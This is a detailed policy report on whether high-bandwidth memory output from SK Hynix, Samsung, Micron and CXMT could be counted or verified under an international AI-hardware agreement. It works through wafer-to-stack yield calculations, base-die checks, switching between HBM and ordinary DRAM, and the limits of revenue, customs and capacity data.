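# Counting high-bandwidth memory output through its suppliers and bonding tools

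## High-bandwidth memory and the idea of counting it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that manufacturers build in layers and mount beside a processor. Almost every accelerator, meaning a processor specialised for AI, now uses it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. An international agreement to limit AI hardware would have to establish how much hardware each party makes. The usual proposal is to add up the computing speed of the accelerators. Counting the memory might be easier, because it comes from so few companies and goes almost entirely into AI.

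### The parts of a stack

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the ordinary working memory of phones, laptops and servers. In a conventional computer, the DRAM sits on separate chips and sends data to the processor across the circuit board through fairly narrow channels. HBM arranges the same kind of memory differently, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes for general readers. A manufacturer cuts silicon wafers into dies (individual pieces of circuitry), lays several DRAM dies on top of one another, and connects them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are tiny vertical electrical connections that run through the dies. A base die underneath connects the memory to the processor. The finished unit, several DRAM dies on one base die, is called a stack.

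Advanced packaging then joins the stacks and the processor in a single package, side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this work and calls its version CoWoS.

In the mid-2000s, AMD, the American processor company, began the work that led to HBM, and SK Hynix produced the first HBM in December 2013. It was first used in 2015, in a graphics card for video games. Nvidia announced a data-centre processor with HBM the following year. Every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses it.

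### Capacity and bandwidth

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, in gigabytes (GB). Its bandwidth is how much data can move between it and the processor each second, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (TB/s). Six stacks of HBM3E, a recent generation, hold 216 GB and supply 7.2 TB/s, according to *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (2026), a paper on memory for large language models. That is 36 GB and 1.2 TB/s per stack. At full bandwidth, a processor could read all 216 GB about 33 times a second.

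Stacking memory chips increases bandwidth because the connections are short and many run in parallel. *Benchmarking High Bandwidth Memory on FPGAs* (2020) measured up to 425 GB/s from the HBM on a programmable processor card, roughly ten times what two channels of ordinary DRAM delivered on the same board.

Accelerators need it because they can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed them. A formula known as the roofline model, which *BOPS, Not FLOPS!* (2018) sets out, gives the upper limit on a program's speed:

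attainable speed = the lower of (operations per byte × memory bandwidth) and (peak computing speed)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a program does on each byte it fetches. The paper gives the example of a machine with a bandwidth of 13.8 GB/s and a peak of 57.6 billion operations per second. A standard supercomputing benchmark does 6.1 operations per byte, so the memory could support about 84 billion operations per second, and the processor is the limit. A program that did only two operations per byte would reach just 27.6 billion operations per second, leaving more than half the processor idle. Language models are often limited by memory in this way when they generate text, since they must read many stored parameters for each small piece of output. A tally of rated computing speed can therefore overstate what a set of accelerators will do, which is one reason to consider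 memory.

### What a count would serve

The most detailed text to work from is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computation. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators must be in a declared and monitored facility. Article VI extends the monitoring to the factories so that inspectors can follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and it names HBM fabrication as one of the steps to watch. Its paragraph 7 lets the coalition's council limit the total number of AI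 chips made in a year, to stop a party from building up spare production, leaving the agreement and racing ahead before the others can respond.

An annual limit requires an annual figure for output, in a unit that all the parties accept. Less ambitious policies need such a figure too. In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, proposed using a yearly intelligence assessment of what China can make itself to set the ceiling for American chip sales to China. A large error in that assessment would make the ceiling wrong too.

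### Declaration, estimate and verification

People speak of "counting" chips when they mean quite different activities, and the errors differ accordingly.

A declaration is a producer's own statement of what it made. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chip manufacturers and their suppliers register their facilities with an international body and report volumes, specifications and sales. The producer has the best data, but both it and its government may have reasons to distort them.

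An estimate comes from an outsider who infers output from public information. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is a careful example. It estimates how much of the world's HBM four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) consume each quarter. It builds on Epoch's earlier tally of finished chips, so an error in that tally would probably carry over into the memory figure. It also estimates use, and output can exceed use when somebody is stockpiling.

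Estimates of production inside China are much rougher. AI Frontiers gives a best guess, which it calls highly uncertain, of about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 accelerators. It assumes eight stacks per accelerator and a yield (the share of packaged chips that work) of 70%. Seven million times 0.7, divided by eight, is 612,500, which matches the estimate only if the 7 million are stacks. If they were dies, with eight in each stack, they would be enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators. The word "dies" is almost certainly a mistake, but a treaty body that used the figure without seeing the calculation could be off by a factor of eight.

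Verification means that an inspector with access rights checks a claim against physical evidence or records that the producer would find hard to falsify. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the register with factory output logs, customs documents and buyers' purchase data. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections of chip plants to confirm that they do not exceed a cap on chip output. Verification generally needs a declaration to test. It costs more than the other two and requires more from the companies, and no international body yet has the authority to do it for chips.

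### The argument from concentration

In the notes to Article VI, Scher and colleagues base the case for watching memory makers on how few of them there are. Two or three companies dominate HBM. Other parts of the AI chip supply chain are also concentrated. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors themselves, and perhaps two or three of its plants run the process that most AI chips use. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues conclude that the supply chain "would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", and they suggest starting with HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow. They caution that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already makes some notable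 AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach the same conclusion by asking which parts of an agreement would stop working as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They argue that hidden data centres become harder to find, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips is less affected, because every chip still has to come through TSMC's packaging lines, one of three HBM makers and a handful of plants. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at those places. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, makes the point more generally: new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources, and fewer facilities then need monitoring.

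These three findings are not independent, because Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their monitoring regime from Scher and colleagues, and Koopmanschap also co-wrote the earlier paper with Al Ramiah. The works show that there are few places to monitor, which is a real advantage, but none of them tests how accurately anyone could count the stacks leaving an HBM plant.

These texts treat memory as one of several checkpoints on the way to a finished accelerator, which is what the authors want to count. If concentration were the only test, ASML's lithography machines would rank first, with one maker in the world, and TSMC's packaging lines would come next. HBM, with three makers, would rank below both.

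Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing speed, and write that a chip's other features, including HBM, matter less than the number of operations per second. But under their definitions, a cluster also needs monitoring if its accelerators together carry more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. They say this is to prevent illicit training spread across many small sites. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's H200 carries 141 GB and its B300 carries 288 GB, so a cluster of ten H200s or five B300s would need monitoring because of memory alone.

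Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered memory but preferred computing speed, because they judged memory operations per second too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger for a pause. That objection is sound for measures of how a system performs while running. They do not discuss the number of stacks a factory ships, which is a much simpler quantity.

Nobody seems to have proposed an agreement that would count or cap HBM output itself. Searches of research papers and the open web found no such proposal, though they did not cover news archives. In Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals, two include caps on chip production and six include tracking of it, but the survey's tables have no row for memory.

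The closest thing in force is a US export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, last updated in February 2025, covers some shipments of HBM to packaging companies abroad. For packaging sites outside a trusted group, the finished chips must come back to the exporter, who confirms that they contain as many HBM units as went out. A gap of more than 1% raises a "red flag", and an exporter who cannot resolve it must report it to BIS within 60 days. The US government therefore already treats HBM as something companies can count to within about 1%, at least when it moves between sites. The rule does not address the harder problem of counting how many units a factory made in the first place.

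### Four advantages that could fail separately

The case for counting HBM combines four claims: few companies make it, few companies sell the tools for stacking it, it comes in a standard unit, and it has little use outside AI. Any one could be false even if the other three are true, so each needs its own test.

The three big suppliers produce 97% of the world's HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to account for the remaining few percent, because that could be one party's entire production. The Chinese memory maker CXMT already manufactures an older generation of HBM. The claim about the number of producers holds only if the output of everyone outside the big three is either small enough for the other parties to ignore or open to the same scrutiny.

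The main tools are bonders, machines that align and join dies. If a few vendors sell all of them, their sales records give an upper limit on how many stacks a country could assemble. Al Ramiah and colleagues list equipment for making HBM among the items to track, along with machines for hybrid bonding, which joins copper and insulating surfaces directly, without solder bumps. But a limit based on known vendors doesn't hold if a producer can buy from an unknown one, and it is loose if outsiders can't tell how fast the machines run.

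A unit for counting HBM should let an outsider convert between wafers, stacks, gigabytes and bandwidth with factors that stay fixed for the life of an agreement. The stack looks promising because each has exactly one base die, but stacks vary in how many dies they contain and how much each die holds. *Scaling the Memory Wall*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the industry quotes HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity, because making the vias is the main step that turns ordinary memory wafers into HBM wafers. The ratio of capacity to bandwidth is also a design choice. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for running language models, sketches a version of HBM with less capacity and the same bandwidth. It would use less energy but cost up to about 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. A limit written in gigabytes would give producers a strong reason to build it.

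The best evidence on use comes from Epoch AI. It describes HBM as made almost exclusively for AI, whereas the four American chip designers it covers took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. That is a solid reason to count memory rather than logic wafers, but not to count memory rather than accelerators, which are for AI by definition. Some HBM goes elsewhere, for instance into programmable chips for databases, and *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) describes it as useful for particle physics. A larger worry is AI that needs less HBM. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* examines a design that keeps a model's parameters in a fast form of flash storage. For the two models it analyzes, the remaining memory then needs 8 to 24 times less bandwidth per gigabyte than HBM3E provides, and some arrangements of ordinary low-power DRAM meet or nearly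 meet that need. If such designs spread, a count of HBM would miss some of the hardware it was meant to capture.

The size of a memory plant does not show how much HBM it makes, because the three HBM suppliers also make ordinary DRAM and can move production between the two. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, links the growing scarcity of memory for phones, consoles and cars to the suppliers' preference for HBM buyers.

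## From DRAM wafers to finished stacks

HBM starts like any other DRAM, on a 300-millimetre silicon wafer that goes through about 700 processing steps. *HBM*, an article by the American equipment maker Applied Materials, puts the number of additional steps for high-bandwidth memory at around 19. An inspector could follow the silicon through all of them, but the unit to count changes from wafers to dies to stacks, and the manufacturer loses some material at each change.

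### Along the production line

The memory maker knows how many wafers it starts each month. Outsiders have only estimates of that number. They can work out how many dies fit on each wafer, though, because it depends mainly on the size of the die:

dies per wafer ≈ wafer area ÷ die area − wafer circumference ÷ √(2 × die area)

The subtraction allows for incomplete dies at the edge. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, by Lee, Park and colleagues at SK Hynix, gives the size of the memory dies in an eight-layer HBM3 stack as 10.5 by 9.5 millimetres, so a wafer holds about 640 of them. HBM4, the newest generation in production, is larger. SK Hynix's version measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, according to ServeTheHome's conference report *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A wafer would hold only about 450 dies of that size.

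To make the TSVs, the memory maker etches narrow holes into each die, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. It then turns the wafer over and removes material from the back until the copper is exposed. Ten of the 19 extra steps are on the front of the wafer and nine are on the back. Uneven lining or stray copper can spoil a die, and SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of these connections. The memory maker records how many wafers go through the process, and the companies that sell the etching and plating machines know how many they have delivered.

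Grinding leaves the wafer only tens of micrometres thick, so it warps and cracks easily. The manufacturer cuts it into dies and keeps those that work. After this step, a wafer count is useful only with the manufacturer's test results, which show how many good dies each wafer supplied. An inspector would also have to count the scrapped dies, since the manufacturer could report good dies as defective and stack them elsewhere.

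In the SK Hynix process that Lee and colleagues describe, machines place the memory dies on an uncut wafer of base dies. Heating the whole assembly melts all the solder joints at once, and resin then fills the gaps and covers the wafer, a step called moulding. Samsung and Micron instead bond each layer separately with heat and pressure. With either method, one bad joint or an air pocket in the filling can ruin a stack that may contain a dozen or more working memory dies.

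SK Hynix tests each stack before shipping it to the packaging plant, to avoid wasting expensive packaging on a faulty one. This is the best point to count stacks, because each is a single finished object that has passed a test, and both the memory maker and the packaging company, such as TSMC, have a record of the delivery. Some stacks are lost later, when packaging fails. In its model of Huawei's chip production, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. These losses affect a count of accelerators but not a count of the stacks the memory maker produced.

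### From wafers to stacks

Without access to the finished stacks, an outsider has to calculate their number from the wafers:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield ÷ layers

"Layers" here means DRAM dies, excluding the base die. Die yield is the share of dies that work, and stack yield is the share of assembled stacks that work. If each bond succeeds independently with probability p, a stack of N layers succeeds with probability of about p^N.

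Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 500 dies on each. At a die yield of 80%, it produces 4 million good dies. Suppose also that each die holds 3 GB and that 99% of bonds succeed.

The dies are enough to attempt 333,333 twelve-layer stacks. The stack yield is 0.99 to the power 12, or 88.6%, so about 295,000 stacks work, with a total capacity of 10.6 million GB. The same dies are enough to attempt 500,000 eight-layer stacks. The stack yield rises to 92.3%, so about 461,000 stacks work, with a total capacity of 11.1 million GB.

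The second case yields 56% more stacks but only 4% more gigabytes. Both cases use the same silicon, and the difference in gigabytes comes entirely from smaller bonding losses. Two governments with the same data could disagree about whether a factory has expanded if one counts stacks and the other counts gigabytes, so they have to agree on the unit before they argue about the errors.

### Choosing a unit

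Analysts have not settled on a unit for measuring HBM. Epoch AI uses dollars in its data on chip components, and bandwidth in a separate dataset on memory shipped with AI chips. Dollars are a poor choice for a treaty because prices change. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), a quarterly report from a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts that average prices will dip in 2026 and surge in 2027, so a total in dollars would jump in 2027 even if factories made no more memory.

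Gigabytes suit an estimate that starts from wafers, since the result hardly depends on how the producer arranges the dies. An inspector at a packaging plant can instead count stacks as they arrive, but stacks differ in speed as well as capacity. According to SK Hynix figures reported by ServeTheHome, bandwidth per stack has risen from 460 GB/s in HBM2E to 2,048 GB/s in HBM4.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator shows how the choice of unit can change a comparison. Huawei lists it with either 96 GB or 144 GB of memory, and with 4 TB/s of bandwidth either way. Epoch AI infers that both versions carry four stacks, with eight layers each in the smaller version and twelve in the larger. Disabling one stack in the larger version would not explain the smaller one, because it would leave 108 GB and only 3 TB/s. The two versions would be equal in a count of stacks or bandwidth, but the larger would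 be 50% higher in a count of gigabytes.

A declaration could list the stacks by generation, number of layers and capacity per die, which would let anyone calculate both the gigabytes and the bandwidth. Outsiders can check such a list against products on sale. *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, describes 13 dies in each stack of Samsung's HBM3E, made up of 12 memory dies and one base die.

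A limit on production is harder because it needs a single number. A limit on stacks would encourage producers to build taller and faster ones, and a limit on gigabytes would encourage low-capacity designs. Producers would be less able to do either if the agreement limited both.

### Which unknown matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the twelve-layer example.

| Assumption changed | Stacks | Gigabytes |
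|---|---|---|
| None | 295,000 | 10.6 million |
| 450 dies per wafer instead of 500 | 266,000 | 9.6 million |
| 98% of bonds succeed instead of 99% | 262,000 | 9.4 million |
| Die yield of 60% instead of 80% | 222,000 | 8.0 million |
| Stack yield of 60% instead of 88.6% | 200,000 | 7.2 million |

An outsider can determine the number of dies per wafer by measuring a finished product, but only the producer knows the yields. Published yield figures come mostly from press reports that cite unnamed industry sources.

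Reports of Samsung's die yield for HBM4, for example, appear to conflict. In April 2026, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper's estimate that it was still below 60%. In August, TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relayed another report that Samsung had raised the yield of the same generation of DRAM above 80% early in the year. Perhaps the lower figure applied only to dies for HBM, and the higher one to the whole DRAM process. An outsider who used the wrong figure would miscount the stacks by a quarter or a third.

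Reports of "HBM yield" are even harder to use because they often don't define the term. The same August article put Samsung's HBM4 yield at 80%, up from below 60% in February. If the 80% covers everything from wafer to stack, the example factory makes 333,000 stacks. If it covers only stacking, and 20% of the dies fail before stacking, the factory makes 267,000. The first figure is 25% higher than the second.

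Outside guesses about yield can be compared with a company's own figure in at least one case. According to TrendForce, SK Hynix disclosed in 2024 that its HBM3E yield was close to its target of 80%, when the industry had been guessing 60% to 70%. An output estimate based on those guesses would have been 13% to 25% too low.

Yields also change quickly. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in February 2025 that SK Hynix's twelve-layer HBM4 had reached a 70% yield in testing, up from just over 60% at the end of 2024. At Samsung, the rise from below 60% to 80% took about six months and would mean at least a third more stacks from the same number of wafers. An annual count that used one yield for the whole year could therefore be well off, even if that yield was correct when it was measured.

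The p-to-the-N rule adds another error. SemiAnalysis calls it overly simple, because slight unevenness that is harmless in a few layers can add up to a failure in a taller stack. Experiments by Lee and colleagues also show that bonds do not fail independently. Failed joints were concentrated at the bottom of the stack, where the first memory die meets the base die, and at the top, where the last die is thicker than the rest. Neighbouring dies on a wafer tend to warp in the same way, so stacking them together makes a failure more likely. Changing the order of placement to mix the dies increased the warping the process could tolerate from 20 to 30 micrometres either way, so a producer could raise its stack yield without buying new machines.

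Yield is probably the largest unknown for an established supplier, but for one that is growing fast, it may be the number of wafers and when they were started. TechPowerUp (2024), a hardware news site, published TrendForce's estimate that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging. Epoch AI's Huawei model allows five months from wafer to finished chip, and treats published monthly wafer figures as the rate a factory reaches at the end of the year rather than the year's average. Together, these two choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by three quarters. No plausible bonding error in the table has nearly as large an effect.

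### The base-die check

Because each stack has exactly one base die, a much shorter calculation is possible:

stacks = base dies used × stack yield

This calculation doesn't require the number of wafers, the dies per wafer, the die yield or the number of layers. In the twelve-layer example, the factory uses 333,333 base dies to make its 295,000 working stacks. An inspector who knew only the number of base dies would have a firm upper limit on the number of stacks, without assuming anything about yield. An inspector who also knew the number of finished stacks could divide it by the number of base dies to check the company's claimed stack yield.

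The check would also expose a false statement about layers. If the factory declared twelve-layer stacks but took in 500,000 base dies, it would have to explain the excess. There are also few base-die wafers to track. If a wafer holds 500 base dies and all of them work, the factory needs only 667 base-die wafers for 10,000 memory wafers.

The value of the check depends on who makes the base dies. Up to HBM3E, the memory companies made them on their own DRAM lines, so they held the base-die records along with all the others. For HBM4, the three suppliers have chosen different sources. SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, which makes them on a 12-nanometre-class process, while Samsung uses the 4-nanometre process of its own foundry, a business that makes logic chips to order, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). TSMC also named the 12-nanometre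 process for HBM4 in a presentation reported by TrendForce (2025). Micron planned to keep using its own DRAM process for HBM4 and move to TSMC only with the next version, HBM4E, according to Korean press reports cited by TrendForce.

For HBM4, then, only SK Hynix's base dies also appear in another company's records, those of TSMC. TSMC also packages most AI chips, so it could compare the base dies it sent to SK Hynix with the finished stacks that came back. Samsung said in its July 2026 results that demand for base dies had helped its foundry's revenue, but an inspector would still be checking one part of Samsung against another. Most HBM in 2026 is still HBM3E, for which no outside foundry has any records.

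Coverage should improve with HBM4E, when Micron is due to join SK Hynix at TSMC. The Korean press reports that SK Hynix may give some of the work to Intel, though the company said some of the reports were untrue. If the work is split, an inspector would have to add up the records of both foundries to get SK Hynix's total.

A producer could defeat the check by stockpiling base dies. That would be expensive, since a Korean newspaper estimates that TSMC's HBM4 base dies may cost three to four times as much as SK Hynix's memory dies. Making base dies in-house is more practical. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) points out that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could copy Micron and make HBM4 base dies on a memory process, with some loss of speed. No foundry outside China would then know how many CXMT had made.

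### Switching between HBM and ordinary DRAM

Memory makers move wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM in response to delays and prices. In March 2026, Micron's chief executive said the company's other memory was earning higher margins than HBM. In April, TrendForce relayed a report that SK Hynix would cut its planned HBM4 shipments for the year by 20% to 30%, after delays to Nvidia's next accelerator, and use the capacity for HBM3E and server memory. Because suppliers have commercial reasons to switch, an inspector couldn't assume that a fall in HBM output was an attempt to hide something.

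The switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM is easiest to see at the TSVs. SemiAnalysis explains that a company converting its capacity has to add machines to etch and fill these holes, grinders to expose them, and equipment to attach the wafer to a temporary carrier. It also needs more capacity for making solder bumps, because most HBM wafers have them on both sides. These machines are the main bottleneck in a conversion, and a factory without them cannot make HBM, however many DRAM wafers it processes.

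Analysts already use TSV capacity to estimate HBM output. In 2024, TrendForce used each company's capacity to project that HBM would take 35% of advanced DRAM wafers by the end of the year, the trade publication I-Connect007 reported. But capacity is only an upper limit, because the TSV machines can stand idle when ordinary memory is more profitable. An inspector would need to know how many wafers went through them.

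A count of memory wafers with TSVs would miss the wafers used for top dies, which skip the TSV steps because a top die has nothing above it to connect to. That is one wafer in twelve for twelve-layer stacks, or one in eight for eight-layer stacks. The base dies also have TSVs, so if the company makes them itself, an inspector has to count their wafers separately from the memory wafers.

According to the TrendForce comparison in TechPowerUp, HBM dies are 35% to 45% larger than dies of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory, at the same capacity and on the same process. A wafer of HBM therefore holds roughly 26% to 31% fewer gigabytes, before counting HBM's extra yield losses. If a factory processes as many wafers as before but ships much less memory, a move to HBM is one likely reason.

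HBM also takes one and a half to two months longer to make than DDR5. An inspector at the TSV machines would see a switch to HBM well before the first additional stacks reached a packaging plant. An inspector who relied on shipments would not learn of it until months' worth of HBM was already in production.

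## What the three suppliers' records reveal

SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The total exceeds 100% because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung ranked third.

| Share of HBM revenue | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
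| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Two-thirds of Samsung's gain came in one quarter. A research director at Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Counterpoint's table and the 97% figure from AI Frontiers both show extreme concentration. Counterpoint's table has no row for other producers. The AI Frontiers figure, published in February 2026, is a share of wafers and leaves 3% for all other producers, including the Chinese company CXMT.

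HBM shares are also easy to confuse with shares of all DRAM, where the suppliers rank differently. Samsung led the larger DRAM market with 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, followed by SK Hynix with 29%, Micron with 21% and CXMT with 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

### Why revenue is a poor guide to output

A company's share of revenue differs from its share of gigabytes because the three suppliers charge different prices per gigabyte. Newer generations cost more, and buyers signed their contracts at different times. SK Hynix committed to long-term agreements earlier than its rivals, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Those agreements set a floor and a ceiling for prices, so SK Hynix gained less when DRAM prices rose.

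The same article reports that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, as HBM3E got cheaper and HBM4 was late, while ordinary DRAM prices surged. In the following quarter, SK Hynix's total DRAM revenue grew by more than 40%, although the industry shipped only about 4% more units, according to ITHome. An inspector who measured production by revenue would have mistaken what was mostly a price increase for a large increase in output.

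SK Hynix's shares of HBM shipments and revenue were close in at least one quarter. The company cites a Counterpoint estimate that it had 62% of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, when it had 64% of revenue. This implies that it earned roughly 9% more per unit than its two rivals did on average. The gap between the two shares could be wider for Samsung in 2026, since it was early with HBM4. If Samsung's average price per gigabyte was 20% above its rivals', its 33% of revenue would correspond to only 29% of the gigabytes.

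TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) adds that suppliers were starting to base prices more on the value of a wafer and less on the price per bit. Revenue may therefore follow wafers more closely than gigabytes in future, but outsiders would still need to know the price per wafer to convert revenue into wafers.

Market researchers also revise their figures. LaPedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* reports that Counterpoint first put SK Hynix's HBM share for the third quarter of 2025 at 57% and Samsung's at 22%. Counterpoint later revised each figure by one percentage point. It made a larger revision for CXMT, the producer about which a treaty body would most want reliable figures. Counterpoint first estimated CXMT's share of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 7%, but the table it published in September lists 10%, which is over 40% more revenue.

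### What outsiders can look up

Company accounts are the firmest public record, since auditors check them, but they rarely show HBM separately. SK Hynix has disclosed that HBM was about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron announced HBM revenue of more than $1 billion for its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and nearly $2 billion for its fourth. Epoch AI uses such disclosures to estimate the size of the whole market:

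world HBM revenue = one company's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the market

Counterpoint Research (2025) put SK Hynix's DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $13.7 billion, with HBM making up 40% of it, or about $5.5 billion. Dividing that by SK Hynix's 57% share of the HBM market gives a market total of $9.6 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure of $9.5 billion. An error of one percentage point in SK Hynix's share changes the total by about 2%, and the same error in Micron's share changes it by about 5%. The method also depends on an estimate of Samsung's sales, which Counterpoint needed to work out the other companies' shares.

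Outsiders rely on capacity estimates for wafers. In October 2025, TrendForce put SK Hynix's TSV capacity at 150,000, presumably in wafers a month, and ranked it first. By September 2026, according to TrendForce, the Korean newspaper ETNews was citing industry estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 HBM wafers a month each for SK Hynix and Samsung, three to four times Micron's level. At the yields of the example factory in the previous section, 150,000 wafers would make 4.4 million twelve-layer stacks a month and 200,000 would make 5.9 million. For one company, the difference is enough memory each month for more than 180,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

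The suppliers' shares of capacity also differ from their shares of revenue. On these estimates, Samsung has as much HBM capacity as SK Hynix, but it earned only two-thirds as much from HBM in the second quarter. Micron has roughly 11% to 14% of the three companies' capacity and 18% of their revenue. Idle machines, low yields and different prices could each explain part of the mismatch. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that SK Hynix had moved capacity to ordinary DRAM because a technical problem had delayed its HBM4.

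Announcements of new factories are of limited use, because suppliers can also expand inside existing buildings. Early in 2026, TrendForce described major manufacturers converting plants for NAND, the flash memory used for storage, to support HBM production. The date a product started shipping can also be uncertain. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung began commercial shipments of HBM4 in February 2026. TrendForce's June bulletin puts the start in the second quarter, and The Korea Times, citing Counterpoint's projections, puts Korean suppliers' start in the fourth. Some of these dates may refer to samples or small batches and others to volume production, but an outsider choosing among them could be wrong by more than half a year.

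Customs data have the advantage of recording physical shipments. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported an analysis by SemiAnalysis in which South Korean export data showed HBM shipments shifting sharply from Taiwan to Malaysia. It is unclear, however, whether Korean trade statistics separate HBM from other memory. The international tariff system has one six-digit code for all memory chips, which countries can subdivide as they like. If HBM shares a Korean code with other products, analysts have to infer which shipments contain it from their value and destination. Expensive memory sent to Taiwan is probably HBM on its way to TSMC. Memory sent to Malaysia is harder to interpret, since it could be HBM for packaging or ordinary DRAM for servers.

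Export figures can also be organised by customer instead of destination. The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* reported in December 2024 that SK Hynix exported most of its HBM to the United States. Much of that memory probably went to TSMC in Taiwan first. Customs data also exclude any stack that stays in the country where it was made. Micron is expanding HBM production in Taiwan, so some of its stacks could reach TSMC without crossing a border.

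### What only the companies know

The memory makers keep three sets of figures that would remove most of the guesswork. The number of wafers they start would replace the capacity estimates. Their yields, for dies and for finished stacks, would supply the largest unknown in converting wafers to stacks. Their shipments by customer would show where the stacks went, and an inspector could check these figures against the buyers' records.

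All three companies must have these figures to run their business, and occasionally some become public. TechRadar described an internal Samsung roadmap, spotted by the German technology site ComputerBase, that projected how much HBM Nvidia, Google and other customers would buy in 2026. Market research firms sell estimates of the rest. The contents page of the August 2026 edition of TrendForce's quarterly HBM report lists each supplier's output, TSV capacity and market share, along with average prices. A treaty body could buy the report, but it would get an analyst's estimates, with no right to inspect the records behind them.

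Some of the missing information is in the buyers' records. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and its accounts divide this into raw materials, unfinished products and finished goods, but don't show how much of the raw material is HBM. A stack that Nvidia has bought but not yet used appears in neither the memory maker's inventory nor any count of finished accelerators.

### Epoch AI's residual

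Epoch AI's study of chip components is probably the best test of how much can be learned from public records. It compares the four American designers' use of HBM with the estimated supply in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and labels the remaining supply "Other".

The study measures HBM in dollars because the best figures for the whole market are in dollars. Micron estimated the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI divides the annual totals into quarters using the calculation described above, which is based on company revenue and market share.

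To estimate use, it starts with the number of accelerators of each type:

HBM used = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

A million Nvidia B300s, with 288 GB each, would use about $4.5 billion of HBM at an illustrative price of $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 95%. The memory per accelerator is public, but the number of accelerators is an estimate whose quality varies by company. Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had made, whereas Epoch AI infers Google's numbers from press reports and from comments by Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips.

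The memory goes into a package about eight weeks before the accelerator is sold, so the study assigns two-thirds of the HBM in each quarter's sales to the quarter before. It also counts the HBM in accelerators that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold. In April 2025, for example, US export restrictions stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the estimated cost of making an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports.

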